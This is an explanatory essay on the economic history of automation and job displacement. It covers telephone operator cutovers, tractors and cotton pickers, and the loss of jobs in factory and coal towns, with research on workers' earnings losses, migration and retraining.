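Early telephones had no dials. A caller told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect the two lines. By 1920 AT&T, which owned most of the American telephone network, was the country's largest employer, and operators made up about half of its workforce. They were nearly all white, American-born women, and most were 25 or younger.

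Dial telephones let callers operate the switches themselves. AT&T's companies installed their first in 1919. Dial telephones made up 32 percent of the companies' telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover itself, called a cutover, took only minutes.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these cutovers to measure what happened when machines took over a common job. They collected the cutover dates from AT&T's archives and from more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main comparison covers 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had a cutover by 1940. Larger cities tended to convert earlier, so they adjusted for population. Some of the remaining differences in timing look accidental. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar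 mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. This closed a common route into work. Turnover was so high that, by Feigenbaum and Gross's estimate, about 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 held the job at some point.

### What the next young women did instead

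The loss of operator jobs did not noticeably reduce employment among the young women who came of age afterwards. The share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the share with any job rose by 0.03 points. The second estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so employment could have fallen by as much as operator jobs did, but not by much more.

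The table shows how the jobs of working women in this age group changed after a cutover, according to Feigenbaum and Gross. The changes for sales clerks and other office clerks are small enough to be due to chance.

| Occupation | Change in share of working women (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 |
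| Beauty parlor workers | +0.12 |
| Sales clerks | +0.08 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 |
| Other office clerks | −0.26 |

Occupational shares have to add up to 100 percent, so other occupations were bound to gain when operator jobs disappeared, but which ones gained differed by age. Women in their early twenties often went into secretarial work, which paid about as well as operating a switchboard. Teenagers more often went into restaurant work, which paid less. The typical pay of the occupations women worked in fell by about 2 percent for those aged 16 to 20 and hardly changed for those aged 21 to 25. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in young women's wages, but their wage data are too noisy to exclude a change of 10 percent.

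Unlike the jobs that cheaper boots had created in England, these jobs did not come from cheaper telephone service. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after a cutover, and dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. Instead, employers in other industries seem to have found new uses for the available women. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed such workers before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some employers had wanted to hire these women all along but could not compete with the telephone company. The speed of the adjustment makes this plausible, though they have no direct evidence for it.

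### What happened to women already at the switchboard

Following the operators themselves was harder, because most women changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on FamilySearch, a genealogy website where descendants had already attached census records to their relatives. They traced about 27,500 operators from 1920 to 1930 or from 1930 to 1940, and compared them with working women of similar age and background who had lived in the same neighborhoods.

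Operators whose city had a cutover between the two censuses were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone company operators by the second, and about 4 points less likely to be working at all. Those over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to be working. Those who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and typical pay in their occupations was about 5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

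These averages look modest because most operators would have left anyway. According to AT&T's internal memos, turnover was up to 40 percent a year. In cities without a cutover, only about a quarter of operators still had the job a decade later, though the share was about 40 percent among women over 25. The cutover therefore mostly harmed a minority who had made a career of the work. In that older group, the fall in employment was more than half as large as the loss of operator jobs, so many of the women who would have stayed at the switchboard probably stopped working.

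A smaller survey, published by the federal Women's Bureau in 1933, gives some idea of how displaced operators fared in the first year. Of 78 operators in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries. The other 27, about a third, had neither kind of job. Many of those who found work had first been unemployed and then earned less than before.

The linked records can't show how long recovery took. A cutover could happen at any point between two censuses, so the second census might have been taken nine years after a woman lost her job or only a few months after. Many women had clearly not recovered within several years, but the records don't show whether they did later. The records also list only each woman's occupation, not her own earnings over time, so a woman who took a worse-paid job in the same kind of work would appear unharmed.

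High turnover among telephone operators limits how far their case applies to other occupations. A company that loses 40 percent of its operators each year can cut most of its workforce by not replacing those who leave, which would not work in an occupation where people stay for thirty years. The operators also belonged to a group that employers favored. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, and many offices preferred young white women.

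In the cities where the economy contracted most severely during the Great Depression, young women's employment did fall after a cutover. In manufacturing cities, where most industrial employers wanted men, new jobs were also less likely to make up for the loss. The next generation adjusted more easily where other employers were expanding and wanted the same kind of worker.

### Why one task took nearly a century to automate

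Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889, but AT&T did not convert its last manual exchange until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why the change took so long even though AT&T was not short of money or expertise and made its own equipment.

Telephone operators were absorbed more easily partly because connecting calls was only one of their tasks. They also timed calls, wrote the tickets used for billing, and helped callers who had a wrong number or a faulty line. To replace them, AT&T had to find another way to do each task. It also had to rewire its exchanges, replace its customers' telephones and teach people to dial. It needed mechanics to maintain the switches and regulators' approval to change its prices.

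Even telephone numbers had to change. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but they could not enter a name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T printed letters beside the numbers so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange.

The machines also had to become good enough to replace operators. When AT&T tested them in the early 1900s, it found that they saved little money and gave no better service than operators. Its engineers did not recommend them until 1917, and then only for large cities. Feigenbaum and Gross make a good case that the ties between operators' work and many other parts of the business slowed adoption, but they can't say how much of the delay before 1917 came from this rather than from poor equipment.

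After 1917 the main obstacle was cost. In a network with $n$ subscribers, the number of possible connections is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A telephone network with 10,000 subscribers has about 50 million possible connections, and one with 45,000 has just over a billion. In a big city, a call might pass through several operators, each of whom had to learn more exchange names and reach more switchboard positions. The work per call therefore grew with the city, and a machine that prevented this was very valuable. In a small town, one operator could handle every call, so AT&T had little to gain from replacing her. A few small independent companies adopted automatic switches early because they struggled to staff a rural exchange around the clock. AT&T converted more exchanges as the equipment improved and towns grew. The Depression and the Second World War interrupted the work, but too briefly to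 explain most of the delay.

### Who bore the cost

Automatic telephone switching spread slowly across the country, as machines had in English bootmaking. Most telephones did not have dials until more than 40 years after the independents opened their first automatic exchanges in the 1890s. But the slow spread did not protect operators as it had protected bootmakers. A town's artisans could go on selling handmade boots for years after machine-made ones arrived, because each customer decided separately what to buy. In most cities, however, a single company employed nearly all the local operators and could replace most of them in one night.

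Women also kept becoming operators while the machines spread. The number in the telephone industry rose from 73,000 in 1910 to 182,000 in 1930, so the long delay increased the number of people a cutover could displace. In bootmaking, young men chose to stay out of the trade, which reduced the number of workers machines could displace.

In both cases, some people lost out even though overall employment changed little. English bootmaking lost about 3 percent of its jobs in sixty years. Incumbent bootmakers mostly kept their work, but young men lost a trade that earlier generations could have entered. The employment rate of young American women did not measurably change after a telephone cutover, because later generations mostly found other jobs, but many incumbent operators ended up in worse jobs or in none.

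The evidence that young Englishmen were harmed is weaker than the evidence that American operators were. Vipond shows that young Englishmen stopped becoming artisan bootmakers, but not what they earned instead, and some may have done better. She told Platypus Economics that the slow pace of change let older workers finish their careers, and that a much faster change, as AI might bring, would make this harder.

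Bootmaking jobs also moved from one part of the country to another, even though their total number held steady. Artisan jobs declined in every English county, while Leicestershire and Northamptonshire gained nearly half of the new jobs. A young man in most other counties could still become a bootmaker in 1900, but he would probably have had to leave home.

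## How long did the move out of farming take?

Farming employed far more people than bootmaking or telephone work. In 1880 more than 40 percent of American workers were farmers or farm laborers, and by 1970 about 3 percent were. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, calculated these shares from census records. Their figures imply about 40 percent in 1900 and 16 percent in 1940.

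For much of this time, the farm share of jobs fell only because other industries were growing. Manuelli and Seshadri report in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* that Americans worked about as many hours on farms in 1930 as in 1910. Farm hours then fell by 76 percent by 1970. The decline in the farm share of jobs took ninety years, but most of the drop in farm hours took about forty.

Cheaper food did little to save farm jobs, because people can eat only so much. As farmers produced more, families spent a smaller share of their income on food, so most people who left farming, or never entered it, had to find work in other industries.

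### Why tractors spread slowly

Tractors saved field labor and the time farmers had spent looking after horses and mules. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving at least 3.44 billion hours of work a year. That is the work of about 1.7 million full-time workers, equal to 27 percent of the decline in farm employment since 1910. Their estimate is cautious because they assume that tractors saved no harvest labor after 1944.

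Tractors also freed land. In 1915 American horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres of cropland. As tractors replaced the animals, farmers could use this land to grow food and cotton for sale. Olmstead and Rhode think this almost surely lowered farm prices, which would have hurt farmers whether or not they owned a tractor.

The table shows their figures for the spread of tractors. The last row combines the share of farms in 1959 with the share of horsepower in 1960.

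| Year | Farms with tractors, US (%) | Iowa, Kansas and neighboring states (%) | Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi (%) | Tractors' share of farm horsepower, US (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 10.8 |
| 1930 | 13.5 | 26.5 | 2.1 | 40.0 |
| 1940 | 23.1 | 44.7 | 3.6 | 64.8 |
| 1950 | 46.9 | 71.8 | 18.8 | 87.7 |
| 1959–60 | 72.3 | 88.0 | 47.2 | 96.6 |

Gasoline tractors first appeared in the 1900s. They supplied most of the horsepower on American farms by the late 1930s, after about thirty years, but most farms did not have one until the early 1950s. The two dates differ because large farms bought tractors first.

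Early tractors were enormous and modeled on steam plows. They could plow a field but could not drive between rows of growing corn or cotton to kill weeds, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. The Farmall, introduced in 1924, could do both jobs. Rubber tires, which manufacturers began fitting in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling too. Even so, about four-fifths of the farms that had a tractor in 1940 also kept horses or mules.

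Competition from tractors also made horses cheaper. Adjusted for inflation, a grown horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Breeders cut back sharply, but farmers went on using the animals they had, whose average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12 in 1935. Olmstead and Rhode argue that cheap horses delayed the adoption of tractors, much as cheap labor had kept handlooms in use.

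In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and labor each year. Holding horse prices at their 1910 level barely changed the number of tractors, because the animals were a small part of the cost of farming with horses. Labor was a larger part. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half between 1930 and 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Farmers therefore had little reason to save labor during the Depression and a strong reason afterwards.

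If wages had stayed at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30 percent fewer tractors in the late 1950s. It also predicts far too few tractors if their quality had not improved. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that the quality of the average new tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. The model fits the data partly because they chose its parameters to match the number of tractors in 1910 and 1960. It also fits the number of tractors in the years between, but the number of horses it predicts falls too quickly after 1940.

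Farm wages doubled in the 1940s, according to Manuelli and Seshadri's figures. Wages should have fallen if tractors had been displacing workers faster than other employers could hire them. The figures therefore suggest that, for that decade, Manuelli and Seshadri are wrong to conclude that machines did much to push people off farms and into cities.

### Did the cotton picker push workers out?

The case that machines displaced workers is stronger in cotton. Much of the South's cotton grew on plantations, where sharecroppers farmed a landowner's plot in return for part of the crop. Many sharecroppers were Black, and segregation gave them further reasons to leave. Picking was the hardest task to mechanize, and International Harvester began commercial production of a picking machine only in 1948. Peterson and Kislev (1981), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, report that machines harvested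 6 percent of the crop in 1949, 78 percent in 1964 and all of it by 1972. Adoption time was therefore at most 16 years, about half as long as for the power loom.

Cotton-harvesting machines spread from west to east, largely because of costs. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, estimate that in 1949 a western farmer paid about 7 cents a pound to harvest cotton by machine and 13 cents by hand. In the Southeast, hand picking was still slightly cheaper, and farmers there hardly used the machines until the 1960s. Planters in the Mississippi Delta could have saved money with machines from the start, but until the late 1950s they needed people to weed the fields by hand. Some kept their workers and let the number fall by attrition.

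People who were there disagreed about whether machines displaced farm workers. Mae Bertha Carter, a former cotton farm worker, remembered the machines' arrival as "the time we was told to leave the farm". In 1954 planter after planter in the Delta told Pedersen and Raper, who were studying plantations there, that machines had not displaced anyone on their land. Planters had an obvious reason to say this, but many workers had left before the machines came.

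Economists have disagreed as well. In *The Economics of Technological Change and the Demise of the Sharecropper* (2009, first published in 1967), Day modeled farming in the Delta. He found that unskilled labor was scarce there in the 1940s but in surplus in the 1950s, so workers were mostly pushed out in the later decade. Peterson and Kislev objected that his model had machines picking all of the Delta's cotton by 1957, when the actual share in Mississippi was 17 percent. He also ignored falling cotton prices, which led farmers to plant less.

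Peterson and Kislev (1986) instead estimated how the supply of pickers and the demand for them responded to wages, prices and machine costs. They attributed 79 percent of the decline in hand picking to higher wages outside farming and 21 percent to cheaper machine harvesting. Their 1981 draft had attributed all of the decline to wages outside farming.

Grove and Heinicke repeated the exercise for twelve states from 1949 to 1964, with better cost data, and nearly reversed the result. In one version of their calculation, the cost of machine picking fell by 4.1 percent a year, and each 1 percent fall reduced demand for hand picking by about 1.6 percent. After allowing for the effect on wages, this lowered the amount of cotton picked by hand by 5.7 percent a year:

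$$\frac{5.7}{12.3} \approx 47\%\ \text{of the actual annual decline}$$

Other versions gave 56 to 65 percent. Leaving crop yields out of the demand for pickers, as Peterson and Kislev did, lowered the figure to 10 percent. That omission is hard to defend, since a farmer with a bigger crop needs more people to pick it.

Grove and Heinicke estimate that outside wages explained at most about a quarter of the decline in hand picking. This estimate is weaker than their evidence that machines mattered, because outside wages and cotton yields rose together, which made their effects hard to separate. In some versions of the analysis, higher outside wages appeared to increase hand picking slightly.

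It also identifies a cause that the earlier studies left out. From 1956 to 1958, a federal program called the Soil Bank paid farmers to take land out of cotton. In 1958 they withdrew 4.9 million acres, equal to 29 percent of the area planted two years before. Hand picking fell unusually fast while the program ran. Some pickers therefore lost work because there was less cotton to pick.

Data on pay don't settle the dispute. The real pay rate per 100 pounds of cotton picked fell 31 percent between 1949 and 1964, which suggests that demand for pickers was falling faster than supply. Peterson and Kislev replied that higher yields let a worker pick more in an hour. By their figures, real hourly farm wages in the cotton states rose about 10 percent between the early 1950s and the early 1960s. But manufacturing wages rose 27 percent, so farm workers fell further behind.

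The historian Gavin Wright proposed treating the 1940s and 1950s separately, which resolves much of the disagreement. The picker could not have displaced anyone before farmers could buy it. During the Second World War, the armed forces and war industries drew so many people off the land that real farm wages more than doubled between 1940 and 1946. In *The Second Great Emancipation*, Holley (2000) argues that Delta planters mechanized after their workers had left.

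An earlier disaster, the Mississippi flood of 1927, shows that departures could lead to mechanization. The flood drove many Black families out of the counties it covered, and the Black population there stayed lower. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu 2014) compares these counties with similar ones nearby that stayed dry. It finds that landowners in the flooded counties gradually modernized their farms and invested more in equipment. They had tried to stop their workers from leaving, which suggests that they had not wanted to replace them with machines. Rebuilding after the flood may explain some of the investment, but the workers left before the landowners mechanized, which fits Holley's account.

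By the later 1950s, machines and farm programs were removing work from people who had stayed. But Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of Black migration from the South in the 1950s to the mechanical cotton picker alone. Some of the people it displaced stayed in the area or left years later.

### What occupational statistics miss

Deming and colleagues compared the decline of farming with later changes by dividing all jobs into 20 groups and measuring how much each group's share changed over a decade. They call the total "churn":

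$$\text{churn} = \sum_{j=1}^{20} \left| s_{j,\text{end}} - s_{j,\text{start}} \right|$$

Here $s_j$ is the share of workers in occupation group $j$. If farming's share falls by 4 percentage points and office work's share rises by 4, churn is 8 points, because the measure counts both changes.

Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970, when farming's share of jobs fell by more than 13 percentage points and transportation's fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars replaced railroads. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, a later version of the study, Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) found that churn was lower from 1990 to 2017 than in any earlier period since 1880. Computers spread through offices during those later years, and many people feared that automation would cause mass unemployment.

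Churn was very low up to 2019 but seems to have risen afterward, enough to make it higher for 2010 to 2022 as a whole than in any period since the 1970s. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5 percent of all jobs in 2013 to 5.7 percent in 2023, while jobs in science, engineering and computing grew quickly. The churn comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because it sets a twelve-year period against ten-year ones. The pandemic also makes it hard to tell how much of the change was due to technology.

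High churn can occur without many people losing their jobs. If people farm for 45 years and their ages are evenly spread, about 22 percent retire each decade, so farm employment can fall by that much without dismissals, provided no young people replace them. Between 1930 and 1970, hours of farm work fell by about 30 percent a decade. By this rough calculation, retirement could have accounted for much of the decline, but many people must also have left farming mid-career, especially since some young people were still entering it.

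Workers can also suffer serious losses when churn is low. A telephone operator who became a typist stayed in the same broad group, office work. If she never worked again and a younger woman became a typist instead, the shares would be the same. The measure also leaves out migration, as Deming and colleagues point out. Most new jobs were in towns, so workers who left farming usually had to move away from home.

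### Who found other work, and who did not

Most people who left farming, or their children, could find work because other employers were growing. Blue-collar jobs made up about 40 percent of employment in 1880 and still did in 1960, when the workforce was several times larger. Many of these jobs required little schooling. Office and professional work also grew.

The evidence is strongest for wartime demand, because farm wages rose sharply before the cotton picker was on sale. The effect of schooling is harder to measure. The economic historian Robert Margo considered schooling an important long-run cause of Black migration from the South, and people with more schooling were more likely to leave. Migrants might therefore have done better than those who stayed even if they had never left.

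Many migrants earned more in northern cities, but they entered segregated housing and job markets. Economists have found that the postwar migration increased segregation in those cities and that newcomers lowered the pay of Black workers who already lived in the North. Timing also mattered, because southeastern farmers mechanized picking mainly in the 1960s, just as the blue-collar share of American jobs began a long decline, and factories were soon closing in many of the cities that migrants had moved to.

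People who stayed in the cotton districts got little help. The federal government paid for research that made cotton easier to harvest by machine, but proposals to retrain or relocate displaced farm workers failed. Grove and Heinicke find one long-term benefit for Black southerners, which is that planters had less reason to oppose civil rights laws once they no longer needed a large supply of cheap labor.

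No study described here follows individual pickers for long enough to measure how long they took to recover. Some of the places where they worked had still not recovered after half a century. In 2003 Grove and Heinicke wrote that the old cotton belt contained some of the worst rural poverty in the country. The area was poor before the machines came, so the machines cannot be the only cause of its poverty. The economy of the South as a whole moved closer to that of the rest of the country between 1940 and 1970, but Hornbeck and Naidu note that large numbers of Black southerners were leaving during those years. Some of the region's improvement may therefore have come from poor people leaving, whether or not they became better off.

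## Why did places that lost factories and mines stay poor?

Factory employment peaked in the United States and Britain in the 1970s, in France and Italy in the 1980s, and in Germany and Japan in the 1990s, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on the Decline and Recovery of Rust Belt Cities*. Many towns that had depended on factories or mines were still poor decades later. Machines replaced some workers. Other jobs disappeared because imports were cheaper, customers stopped buying what the town produced, or governments changed policies on energy and subsidies.

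These causes are easy to confuse. American coal employment fell by more than half between 2011 and 2021. *Transitional Costs and the Decline of Coal* (Colmer, Krause and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that attributes 92 percent of the fall in coal production between 2008 and 2016 to cheaper natural gas and 6 percent to environmental regulation. Hydraulic fracturing had made gas cheap, so miners did lose their jobs because of a new technology, but it replaced the coal they dug and did not automate their work. In Britain, the coal industry relied on subsidies, which the government began to withdraw in 1985 after a year-long strike.

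### What a trade shock can show about machines

The best-measured case of local job loss followed a trade shock, the surge in Chinese imports after 2000. Between 1991 and 2015, China's share of world manufacturing exports grew almost sixfold, to 17.6 percent, largely because market reforms made its factories far more productive.

The Chinese case is still useful for studying technology because machines and imports can both greatly reduce employers' need for people with particular skills in particular towns. It provides good evidence on how long those people and towns take to recover, but it is a poor guide to how many jobs a machine will destroy. A factory that buys robots can keep its engineers and suppliers and may win orders from its rivals, while one that loses its customers to a foreign competitor may have to close.

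Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, estimate that import competition explains 55 percent of the fall in the share of Americans working in manufacturing between 2000 and 2019. Because this figure comes from comparing places, it leaves out any effect common to the whole country. In a comment on the study, Bertrand (2021) treated the national decline as a separate question from the damage to the most exposed communities. Doubts about how much of the national decline imports explain do little to weaken the evidence that those communities were harmed.

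Industrial robots are much more clearly a labor-displacing technology. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labor markets between 1990 and 2007, using the spread of robots in European industries as an instrument. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 percent. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers in those years, so robots did far less damage than Chinese imports.

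Economists dispute how widely this result applies. Car makers bought more robots than any other industry, so the areas most exposed to robots also had the car industry's other troubles, but Acemoglu and Restrepo report similar results when they treat car making separately. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Dauth and colleagues, found that robots also reduced manufacturing jobs in Germany, but new service jobs fully made up for the loss. Germans already working in manufacturing usually stayed with their employers and took on new tasks, while most of the harm fell on young people entering the labor market. Both results could be right, since employers in the two countries may have used robots differently. Neither study shows how long displaced workers took to recover.

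### What displaced workers lost

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, measured the earnings workers lost after losing a job in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, when unemployment in the western half of the state was above 10 percent. They followed people who had worked for the same firm for at least six years and left when the firm's employment was at least 30 percent below its earlier peak.

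Workers displaced at the end of 1981 earned an average of $21,868 a year between 1974 and 1979. In 1986 they earned $19,759, about $2,100 less after adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, the earnings of workers who kept their jobs rose by about $3,100. The displaced workers were therefore earning about $5,200 a year less than if they had kept their jobs.

For all workers displaced between 1980 and 1986, earnings losses averaged 40 percent of 1979 earnings in the first year and 27 percent in the fifth, with little improvement after the third. Their earnings had started to fall about three years before they lost their jobs, partly because of temporary layoffs. Nearly all of them had stable jobs again within about 18 months. Jacobson and colleagues calculate that unemployment accounted for at most a quarter of what the workers would lose by retirement, and lower earnings in their new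 jobs accounted for the rest.

Workers laid off in a weak economy lost much more of their earnings than those laid off in a strong one. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men aged 50 or under who had lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs. In the third year after the layoff, men earned 26 percent less than expected if national unemployment had been 9 percent when they lost their jobs, and 18 percent less if it had been 5 percent. The gap between men displaced in good and bad times remained after ten years.

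British coal miners lost much more. More than 200 mines were open at the start of the 1980s, but only 26 were open in 1994. By then, over 200,000 miners, almost 90 percent of the workforce, had lost their jobs. *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) compares 2,152 people who left mining for the last time between 1979 and 1995 with manual workers in manufacturing of similar age and pay. The table shows how far the miners' earnings fell below those of the manufacturing workers, as a percentage of the miners' earnings before displacement.

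| Displaced workers | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, long-serving workers | 40% | 27% | – | – |
| American men, displaced in expansions | 25% | – | about 10% | about 10% |
| American men, displaced in recessions | 39% | – | 15–20% | 15–20% |
| British miners, all | 92% | 58% | 44% | 28% |
| British miners with earnings again within four years | 84% | 33% | 29% | 13% |

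The last row is the fairest comparison with Pennsylvania, because Jacobson and colleagues left out people who had no further earnings in the state's records. Including those people would have raised the estimated losses by about 15 percentage points. Five years after losing their jobs, miners who had returned to work were not much worse off than the Pennsylvania workers. The extreme losses among miners as a whole came largely from men who did not work again for years.

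To add up the losses, Rud and colleagues discounted each later year by 5 percent:

$$\text{total loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{15} \frac{d_k}{1.05^{\,k-1}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the loss in year $k$ as a fraction of earlier annual earnings. The total for all miners is 6.0 years of pay. Davis and von Wachter used a similar calculation over twenty years and estimate that American men lost 1.4 years of pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they were displaced, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

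The six-year figure is probably too high. The survey covers only employees, so a miner who became self-employed counts as earning nothing. It also doesn't separate men who were forced out from those who were glad to retire early. But the improvement by year 15 may be partly illusory. Some of the men were nearly 70 by then, and many workers in the comparison group had presumably retired too, which would narrow the gap even if no miner earned more.

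American coal workers had smaller losses over a shorter period. Colmer and colleagues compared 29,500 people who had worked full time in coal from 2007 to 2011 with similar workers who had weaker ties to the industry. Between 2012 and 2019, the coal workers lost an average of 1.6 years of earnings. This average includes people who still had coal jobs, so it understates the cost to those who lost them.

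### Why the new jobs went to other people

Continued import growth does not explain why places exposed to Chinese imports stayed depressed. China's manufacturing exports grew 8.4 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's between 2001 and 2010, then slightly slower than the rest of the world's after that. But Autor and colleagues found in 2021 that the damage lasted until at least 2019. For every 100 manufacturing jobs a place lost to import competition, about 86 fewer of its residents had work of any kind.

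The later study by Autor and colleagues found that the jobs that eventually returned to these places were mostly in health care, education, shops, hotels and restaurants. The new workers were disproportionately young adults, immigrants, US-born Hispanics, women and college graduates. NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* reports that employment of US-born Black and white workers outside manufacturing mostly declined in the exposed places until the late 2010s. Most former factory workers kept working and grew older in the same towns, while other people filled the new jobs.

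Places have also recovered slowly from job losses that trade did not cause. American coal districts that began to decline in 1980 still had lower employment rates more than 25 years later, and the places hit hardest by the recession of 2007 to 2009 had not fully recovered ten years after it ended. Chinese imports had larger effects than either, but the pattern was similar. These cases make it more likely that a sudden, local loss of jobs to machines would also have lasting effects.

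Some manufacturing cities recovered. *The World's Rust Belts* (Gagliardi, Moretti and Serafinelli, 2023) followed 1,993 cities in six rich countries from each country's peak in manufacturing employment to 2010. Cities that had depended more on manufacturing generally had worse job growth afterwards, but 34 percent of the former manufacturing hubs added jobs faster than their country's average. IZA World of Labor's *From steel to skills* reports that nearly half of Germany's former hubs did. However, factory employment peaked late in Germany, so its cities had been losing these jobs for fewer years.

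Cities with more college graduates recovered faster. Autor and colleagues also found that Chinese imports did more lasting harm where fewer people had degrees. Graduates may attract growing industries, but a city with many graduates often also has a university and a large hospital, which employ people whatever happens to the factories. So it is hard to tell how much a manufacturing town would gain from sending more of its young people to college, especially if they then left.

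Gagliardi and colleagues measured total employment, so newcomers may have taken the new jobs in the cities that recovered, as they did in some American places. A steelworker in a city that recovered could still have been out of work for the rest of his life.

### Why people stayed, and why it cost them

Before the research on Chinese imports, most economists expected that if a furniture factory closed in North Carolina, some of its workers would move away, and the harm would be spread thinly among similar workers everywhere. Millions of Americans had left farming that way. After 2000, however, the only groups that shrank noticeably in places exposed to the imports were immigrants and US-born adults aged 25 to 39. The later study found that migration both into and out of these places fell.

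Falling house prices are part of the explanation. When a town's main employer closes, fewer people want to live there, so houses lose value. A family that owns one may not be able to sell it for enough to buy another where jobs are plentiful. Cheap housing also gives people with low incomes a reason to stay. Lower property values and incomes also reduce tax revenue, which leaves the town less to spend on schools and other services that might attract employers.

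Moving often didn't help workers. Colmer and colleagues found little evidence that coal workers recovered their earnings by moving to another labor market, and displaced Pennsylvanians who moved within the state lost slightly more than average. These comparisons could understate how much moving helped if people with the worst prospects at home were the most likely to move. Low migration seems to explain the low employment rates of places better than it explains workers' lost pay. If more people had left, fewer would have competed for the remaining jobs, but the skills of those who left would still have been worth less elsewhere.

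Displaced Pennsylvania factory workers who found new jobs in the same narrow industry earned about 17 percent less than expected in the fifth year after losing their jobs, while those who left manufacturing earned 38 percent less. Former finance, insurance and property workers lost only 3.5 percent, perhaps because many employers could use their skills or because their industry was growing. *Sources of displaced workers’ long-term earnings losses* (2020) attributes most of the losses of people displaced in the 2007 to 2009 recession to the loss of a good match with their old employer or of the value of their specific skills, and only 11 percent to the loss of an employer that paid everyone well.

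That last share may be higher for miners. In 2011 the American coal workers in Colmer and colleagues' study earned $92,000 on average and the comparison group earned $77,000, although only 7 percent of the coal workers had a college degree, compared with 38 percent of the comparison group. Some of the extra pay was presumably compensation for dangerous work or the result of strong unions. A miner could lose that pay without losing any skill, and a safer job might make up for some of the loss. Rud and colleagues could not separate these explanations for Britain.

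A closure also hurts people who never worked at the factory or mine. Laid-off workers spend less in local shops, so the shops need fewer staff. Former miners and shop workers then compete for the same jobs, which holds down pay. The damage is worse in a town with only one or two industries, because local suppliers lose their customers at the same time and other firms have less reason to locate there. Autor and colleagues found some support for this self-reinforcing decline.

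Many people who could not find work ended up on disability benefits or in early retirement. Of men who were British miners in 1981, only about 30 percent had a job in 1991, and around half said they were permanently sick or had retired early. The geographers Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill showed in 1996 that job losses in the coalfields had mostly led men to leave the labor force, so the official unemployment rate badly understated the shortage of work. In the United States, former coal workers also received significantly more in disability payments than similar workers.

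Mining injures people and damages their lungs, so many of these disability claims would have been justified in any economy. But a man with a bad back might have kept a light job at the mine until it closed, then found that nobody else would hire him. Disability benefits protected such men from poverty better than unemployment pay would have, but also made them less likely to return to work, because they risked losing the benefit if they took a job.

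### Did retraining and regional aid speed recovery?

Unemployment insurance did little to offset the long-term losses, because it stops when a person finds work and most of the loss comes afterwards. Only about 40 percent of the displaced Pennsylvanians received it around the time they lost their jobs. For those who collected it for 26 weeks or more, the typical benefit was 78 percent of what they went on to earn, so paying it for longer might have discouraged some of them from taking a new job. Jacobson and colleagues suggested instead paying displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new wages.

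Job-search help was cheap and had a small effect. In an experiment in New Jersey, officials required a random group of unemployed people to attend a two-week workshop on finding work, and then referred some of them to training. The workshop cost a few hundred dollars per person and raised earnings by $450 over a later 12-month period. Those referred to training did not earn significantly more than those who only attended the workshop, though training cost at least $2,300 per person.

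These programs were small compared with the losses. Jacobson and colleagues calculated that even if training earned an excellent return of 12 percent a year, replacing $6,000 of lost annual earnings would require investing $50,000 per worker ($6,000 ÷ 0.12). That was roughly the cost of two years of full-time college, including the wages a student gives up. Typical programs lasted a few months and cost a few thousand dollars, so their failure doesn't show that displaced workers can't be retrained.

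Later evidence is more encouraging. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lose their jobs to imports, offers longer training and income support. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared workers whose applications happened to reach lenient investigators with those whose applications reached strict ones. Workers admitted to the program earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years. By the tenth year, however, their annual earnings were no higher than those of workers who weren't admitted, so the program seems to have helped people recover sooner but not more fully.

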